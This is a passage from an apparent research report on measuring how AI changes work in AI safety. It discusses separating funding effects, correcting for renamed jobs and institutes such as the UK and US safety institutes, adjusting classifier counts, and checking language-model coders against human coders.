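This design has other limits. Few organizations depended on FTX, and some probably found replacement funding. Researchers would also have to reconstruct tasks from old job advertisements, team pages and grant applications, because nobody was keeping task lists at the time. Losing money may not have the opposite effect of gaining it, since a team facing cuts might drop its newest projects first, while a team with a new grant might mostly expand what it already does.

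The large funding increases of 2026 are less useful for this purpose because funders choose whom to support. An organization that receives $70 million probably had unusually promising plans, and its tasks might have changed anyway. Applicants near the cutoff would make a fairer comparison. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. If it shared its rankings with researchers in confidence, they could follow teams that narrowly won a grant and teams that narrowly missed one, all with access to the same AI tools.

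Comparing safety teams with other machine-learning teams can hide automation that affects both. Suppose coding falls from 40% to 15% of working time in both a company's safety team and one of its product teams. Safety grants can't explain the change in the product team, so AI tools are the more likely cause in both. But a researcher who subtracts one change from the other will get zero and may wrongly conclude that AI has automated nothing. To measure displacement, it would be better to compare teams that adopted AI agents at different times, as suggested earlier for canceled hires.

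Comparing a safety team with another machine-learning team is better suited to new tasks. If both teams start reviewing the records of AI agents, the task comes with using agents and is not specific to safety. If only the safety team starts studying whether models recognize when they are being tested, the cause is either developments in safety or safety funding, and the researcher still has to separate the two.

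Model releases can help separate task change from funding growth over short periods. Most budgets change only a few times a year, but a new model arrives on a known date. If a team spends less time drafting test questions in the month after a release, while its budget and staff stay the same, funding is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the model caused the drop is stronger if time falls only on tasks that the new model does clearly better.

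Staff at the developer may have used a new model for months before its public release, so each team's starting date should be the day it got access. Safety teams may also do a lot of testing just before a release, which would make their other work seem to recover afterward. A study could check for this by looking at earlier releases that brought little improvement. If the same pattern appears around those dates, the release schedule is causing it rather than the new model's abilities. Short study periods also miss slow changes, such as a team reorganizing its work around AI agents over a year. If releases are only weeks apart, their effects will overlap.

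### When funding is part of AI's effect

All of these designs are meant to remove the influence of funding. But AI progress itself attracts money to safety, and some of that money pays for new tasks. Removing the influence of funding would therefore also remove part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

Funders describe this connection themselves. Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025, better AI had made it easier to study safety through experiments, leaving a lack of funding and talent as the main obstacles. It responded by calling for proposals on several research directions, which helped more than triple its technical safety giving that year. It says its AI work is urgent in 2026 largely because of rapid progress, including coding agents and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies.

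Governance work may have followed a similar path. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces how research directions in the field began and spread, finds that funding for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023 and says governance "exploded after ChatGPT". ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so comparing 2018 with 2023 can't show how much of the growth it caused. Yearly figures would be more informative.

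An invented example shows how much the treatment of funding matters. Suppose people in the field now spend 45 FTEs on tasks that qualify as new:

- Existing staff moved to 10 FTEs of this work because new models had made it necessary, without any extra money.
- Another 20 FTEs depend on grants that funders made because AI was advancing quickly.
- The remaining 15 FTEs depend on a donor who would have given the same amount anyway.

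All 45 FTEs are reinstatement, but AI progress caused only 30 of them. A study that doesn't control for funding would attribute all 45 to AI progress, and one that holds funding constant would attribute only 10.

Separating the 20 from the 15 requires evidence about why funders gave the money. When they make each grant, funders could record whether they would have made it a year earlier and, if not, which developments changed their minds. The answers will not always be clear. Coefficient Giving is also expanding because it expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready for them. It expects much of these donors' wealth to come from the AI boom, so even a donor who pays no attention to AI safety research may be able to give more because of AI. Where the cause is unclear from the records, a study should publish the full range, which in this example is 10 to 45 FTEs.

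## Correcting for renamed jobs and changed categories

Even after accounting for funding, a study can mistakenly count relabeled work as new. Relabeling means changing the name of a job, field or data category without a matching change in the work. The risk is high in AI safety, where employers have changed job titles, two governments have renamed their safety institutes, and US agencies have changed their word for AI. Researchers can correct for this by comparing what people do rather than what the work is called.

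### Four errors and their direction

| Error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old work under a new title (false creation) | A "trust and safety analyst" becomes an "AI safety operations analyst" with the same duties | Task creation is too high. Displacement is too high as well, because the old title disappears |
| New work under an old title (missed creation) | An "alignment researcher" starts auditing AI agents | Task creation is too low. Displacement is too low if AI has taken over the old duties |
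| An organization adopts or drops the word "safety" | An institute replaces "safety" with "security" | Adopting the word overstates the field's growth, and dropping it understates growth |
| A data provider changes its categories | A job board splits one tag into two | A split looks like a gain in one category and a loss in the other. A merger can hide real changes |

Renaming a job without changing the work adds one job to the count and removes another, so the net change is unaffected. The total headcount can therefore be right even when the estimates of job creation and displacement are both too high.

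### A new word for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their reports, websites and correspondence. The order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so it changes only the name.

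The number of federal job advertisements that mention "artificial intelligence" could now fall suddenly, while the number that mention "Super Intelligence" would rise from almost nothing. Searching for both terms helps, but "SI" is a poor search term because at the National Institute of Standards and Technology it also stands for the International System of Units. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses human abilities, so a company's advertisement with that word may describe different work from a federal one.

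Agencies also use the two terms inconsistently. Giella found both on several agencies' websites, and half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. A comparison of federal and California jobs could therefore show a difference that exists only in the wording.

Data categories have changed too. In August 2026, the topic menu on a news page from NIST (2026) still listed "Artificial intelligence". The topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the new title but keeps its original publication date. Someone who collected it today could conclude that NIST had a superintelligence program in 2017. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* page describes a focus area of the same name. Anyone tracking NSF grants by category name would need to link this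 category to the earlier one.

Some organizations argue that a new name also reflects new work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI Policy program "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. Hammond argues in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that highly capable agents raise different policy questions from older algorithms. That may be true, but the technology changed over several years, so the date of the renaming doesn't show when any new tasks began. A researcher would have to compare the team's earlier and later publications to find out.

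### What changed at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how an organization can seem to enter and leave the field when its name changes. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The government renamed it the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A search for organizations with "safety" in their name would include it only for the 15 months between those two changes.

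The first of those changes to the word "safety" was mostly a renaming. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the taskforce as evolving into the institute, with the same chair and advisory board.

The 2025 change is harder to classify. The table compares the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) with its announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and with a letter from the responsible minister, Kyle (2025), to the chair of a parliamentary committee.

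| Work | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether AI helps with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Studying loss of control over AI | Yes | Still a concern in Kyle's letter |
| Testing AI for bias | Yes | No longer a focus |
| Testing the safeguards on AI systems | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Research on AI-assisted fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not mentioned | Yes, in a new criminal misuse team |

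Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his announcement ended its focus on bias and added a team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* overstated the change by describing an institute now dedicated to countering AI cyber threats. Chemical and biological weapons remained in its remit, and Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. The 2023 paper had already put both safety and security in scope.

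AI did not take over the work on bias, so the end of that work does not count as displacement. Kyle explained that the department was dealing with bias through other programs, so at least part of the work was being done elsewhere. The criminal misuse team may count as task creation, but researchers would need to check whether the Home Office, its partner, was already doing the same work. Testing safeguards should stay on the task list until someone confirms that it has stopped.

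### What changed at the US institute

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the renamed center's duties, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guidelines for securing AI systems. The center would also assess foreign AI systems and international competition, and represent the United States against foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

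Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and competition. Both could be right, since an organization can keep a task while spending less time on it. The statement can't settle the dispute because it doesn't give staffing figures or hours for any duty, or identify which duties were new.

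One project offers firmer evidence of continuity. The institute and Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025, before the renaming. In October 2026, the partnership produced its first benchmark, 600 chemistry questions for assessing the risk of misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that by then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Someone searching by name could count one organization as three, each with a short-lived testing program.

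Work can also disappear from public records without ending. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Anyone compiling a task list from publications would then conclude that testing had stopped, whether or not it had. Later that month, the center asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the help that AI gives a user beyond what that person already knows. The chemistry benchmark also aimed to measure this, so studying "SI-driven uplift" is not new.

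Requiring "safety" in an organization's name would also lower estimates of the whole field's size. The 2025 headcount included 75 FTEs at the UK institute and 10 at the US center, and this requirement would have excluded all 85, nearly 8% of the total.

### Classifying duties with titles hidden

For individual jobs, the best evidence would be pairs of advertisements from before and after a change of title. Nobody appears to have published such pairs for trust and safety, responsible AI, red-teaming or post-training teams (post-training is the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior). In Anthropic's two alignment advertisements, by contrast, the title barely changed while the list of work grew. Some of the added work may be task creation that a comparison of job titles would miss.

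Hiding the titles lets coders judge such pairs without being influenced by the name:

1. Save the original text and its date, from an archived copy if possible. Websites can change old pages, and Hammond's think tank even offers a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every page a user visits. Text copied from that browser would be wrong from the start.
2. Remove the job title, employer, date and general description of the team. Replace "AI", "SI" and similar terms with one neutral word.
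3. Mix the years together, and have two coders assign each duty to the fixed task list.
4. Ask the coders to guess each advertisement's year. If they can do this much better than chance, the wording still reveals the date and may affect their judgments.
5. Restore the titles and dates, and count four groups: old or new duties under an old or new title.

Coders should not remove technical terms that define the task. Replacing "the record of an AI agent's actions" with "output", for example, would make a new task look like an old one. The wording of some duties will therefore still reveal their year, and the fourth step can only measure how often this happens.

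Researchers should report agreement between coders separately for each year, using Cohen's kappa as before. If kappa is 0.8 for advertisements from 2026 but 0.5 for those from 2023, the coders understand the older duties less well, and the baseline for the comparison is uncertain. Someone who worked in the field in 2023 could help them revise the coding rules before they code a fresh sample.

### Applying today's classifier to old postings

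When there are too many job postings to read, researchers can run the same classifier on every year's postings. But a classifier trained on recent postings may miss early safety jobs that were described in older wording, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

A hand-coded sample from each year can correct for this. Precision is the share of selected postings that really are safety jobs, and recall is the share of all safety jobs that the classifier finds:

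corrected count = postings selected × precision / recall

Suppose a classifier selects 80 postings from 2023 and 180 from 2026, an increase of 125%. Its precision is 90% in both years, but its recall is 60% for 2023 and 90% for 2026. The corrected counts are 120 and 180, so the real increase is 50%.

To estimate recall, people have to read postings that the classifier rejected as well as those it selected. Safety jobs are so rare that a random sample of rejected postings may contain none. It would be more efficient to sample heavily from groups likely to contain missed safety jobs, such as old trust and safety or machine-learning postings, and then weight the results to represent the full dataset.

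Running an older classifier on recent postings is a useful second check. If it finds far fewer safety jobs in 2026 than the current classifier does, the difference comes from new kinds of work, new wording for old work, or a broader definition of safety. People can find out which by reading the postings that only the current classifier labels as safety jobs.

### Linking old and new categories

A crosswalk is a table that links each old name or category to its replacement. This one covers the cases above and a change to the tags on the 80,000 Hours job board.

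| Old name | New name | Date | How to link them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce (UK) | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Treat as one organization |
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Treat as one organization, but record the changes in duties |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | CAISI | June 2025 | Treat as one organization, but check each duty |
| CAISI (US) | CAISSI | Autumn 2026 | Treat as one organization |
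| "Artificial intelligence" in federal documents | "Super Intelligence" | September 2026 | Search for both, then read the context |
| "Operations" tag | "Operations" and "strategy" tags | Mid-2024 | Merge the new tags, or reread the old postings |

Of these changes, only the one to the "operations" tag splits a category. Until mid-2024, the board also used that tag for strategy jobs. Of the board's 3,654 AI safety and security postings, 702 have the tag, but that total mixes the earlier and later definitions. Claude estimated that applying the later definition to all of them would give about 554.

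The correction is very rough. It assumes that the balance between the two tags was the same before the split as after it, which nobody has shown. The strategy tag appears on 298 later postings, or 12.2% of them, which implies about 2,440 later postings and 1,210 earlier ones. If 12.2% of the earlier postings were also strategy jobs, there would be 148 of them, and the corrected total would be 702 − 148 = 554. At 6%, the total would be about 629, and at 18%, about 484.

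Some postings also need both tags. An earlier posting that combined operations and strategy belongs in the operations total under either definition, so subtracting it is a mistake. If a third of the 148 postings combined the two, the operations total would be about 603 instead of 554.

Merging the two tags is safer than splitting them, because a researcher can count postings with either tag in every year, counting each posting once, without guessing how the earlier postings divide between them. But the merged count would not show whether strategy work had grown. To find that out, someone would have to reread the earlier operations postings. There are fewer than 702, so at three minutes each this would take at most about 35 hours.

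For larger datasets, coders can apply both sets of categories to a sample from before the change. Suppose they reread 100 old operations postings and find that 50 are operations only, 35 are strategy only and 15 are both. If there were 300 such postings, about 195 (65%) would have the operations tag under the new system and 150 (50%) the strategy tag. With a sample of 100, each share has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and the study should include that uncertainty in its results.

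### Following the same people

Researchers can also ask people what they did before and after their titles changed. An employer's records can identify these people, and time records or a short interview can show how their use of time changed. If someone spends 90% of the week on the same tasks a month after the change, the new title is mostly a relabeling.

The two periods should be close together, because people's work changes for other reasons over several years. Promotions should be treated separately, since they often change both title and duties. Online profiles are a weaker source than employment records because people can rewrite an old title in current terms, just as NIST's page from 2017 now has a title from 2026.

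This method misses people who left before the change or joined after it. If a company dismisses its responsible AI team and hires different people for an "AI safety" team with the same duties, nobody's title has changed. Only a comparison of the two teams' duties would show that the work isn't new.

### When a language model is the coder

A language model can code thousands of old job advertisements, but it may apply today's categories to work that doesn't fit them. Suppose a 2023 advertisement is for someone to check a chatbot's answers for offensive language. A model might label this "red-teaming", even though the job doesn't involve attacking the system. Red-teaming would then seem more common in 2023 than it was, and the study would understate its growth since then.

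The model can correctly apply a modern label to old work. An advertisement for someone to write prompts that provoke offensive answers describes red-teaming, even if the employer never used the word. The label is wrong only if it adds a duty that the text does not contain. The model can also fail to recognize an old term for the same work, which would overstate growth.

To test for this, people can code a random sample from each year without seeing the model's answers. In this invented example, they check 100 advertisements from each year for red-teaming duties.

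| | 2023 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 10 | 40 | 30 points |
| Language model | 22 | 41 | 19 points |

If the model found every case that the people found, it made 13 mistakes in 200 advertisements, an overall accuracy of 93.5%. But 12 of the 13 are in the 2023 sample, and they reduce the measured increase by more than a third. The accuracy for each year matters more than the overall figure, because an error of the same size in both years would have left the increase unchanged.

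Researchers can also rewrite some 2026 advertisements in the vocabulary of 2023 while keeping the duties the same. If the model's labels change, it is responding to the wording. If the model has to quote the passage behind each label, software can check that the quotation appears in the advertisement, which makes invented duties easier to catch. People still need to judge whether the quotation supports the label.

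Human coders know today's vocabulary too, so their answers are not a perfect standard, even with the titles and dates hidden.

### How the count of new jobs falls

The following example uses an invented company with 45 safety jobs in 2026. A job is new by title if nobody had that title in 2023, and new by duties if most of its hours go to tasks that were not on the 2023 list.

| Title in 2026 | Closest title in 2023 | Main work in 2026 | Jobs | New by title | New by duties |
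|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety operations analyst | Trust and safety analyst | Reviewing reports of misuse (old) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Red-team specialist | Responsible AI tester | Attacking chatbots (old) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SI policy adviser | AI policy adviser | Writing policy memos (old) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent oversight engineer | None | Auditing AI agents' actions (new) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alignment researcher | Alignment researcher | Experiments (old), but three people mostly monitor written reasoning (new) | 10 | 0 | 3 |
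| Evaluation engineer | Evaluation engineer | Writing evaluations (old) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **45** | **27** | **8** |

Judged by title, 27 of the jobs (60%) look new, but only 8 (18%) do when judged by duties. Of the 27, 22 are false creation, meaning existing work under a new title. Counting by duties also adds three alignment researchers whose work has changed but whose titles have not, so the count falls by 19 rather than 22.

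The same 22 jobs would distort a count of losses. If the company had 22 people under the three old titles in 2023, comparing titles would make all those jobs appear lost. A researcher who knew the company had also adopted AI tools might attribute the loss to automation, although people still do the work.

Even the figure of eight counts jobs rather than time, and all 45 people may split their time between new and old tasks. If new tasks take up 70% of the time in the eight jobs and 10% in the other 37, they add up to 9.3 FTEs.
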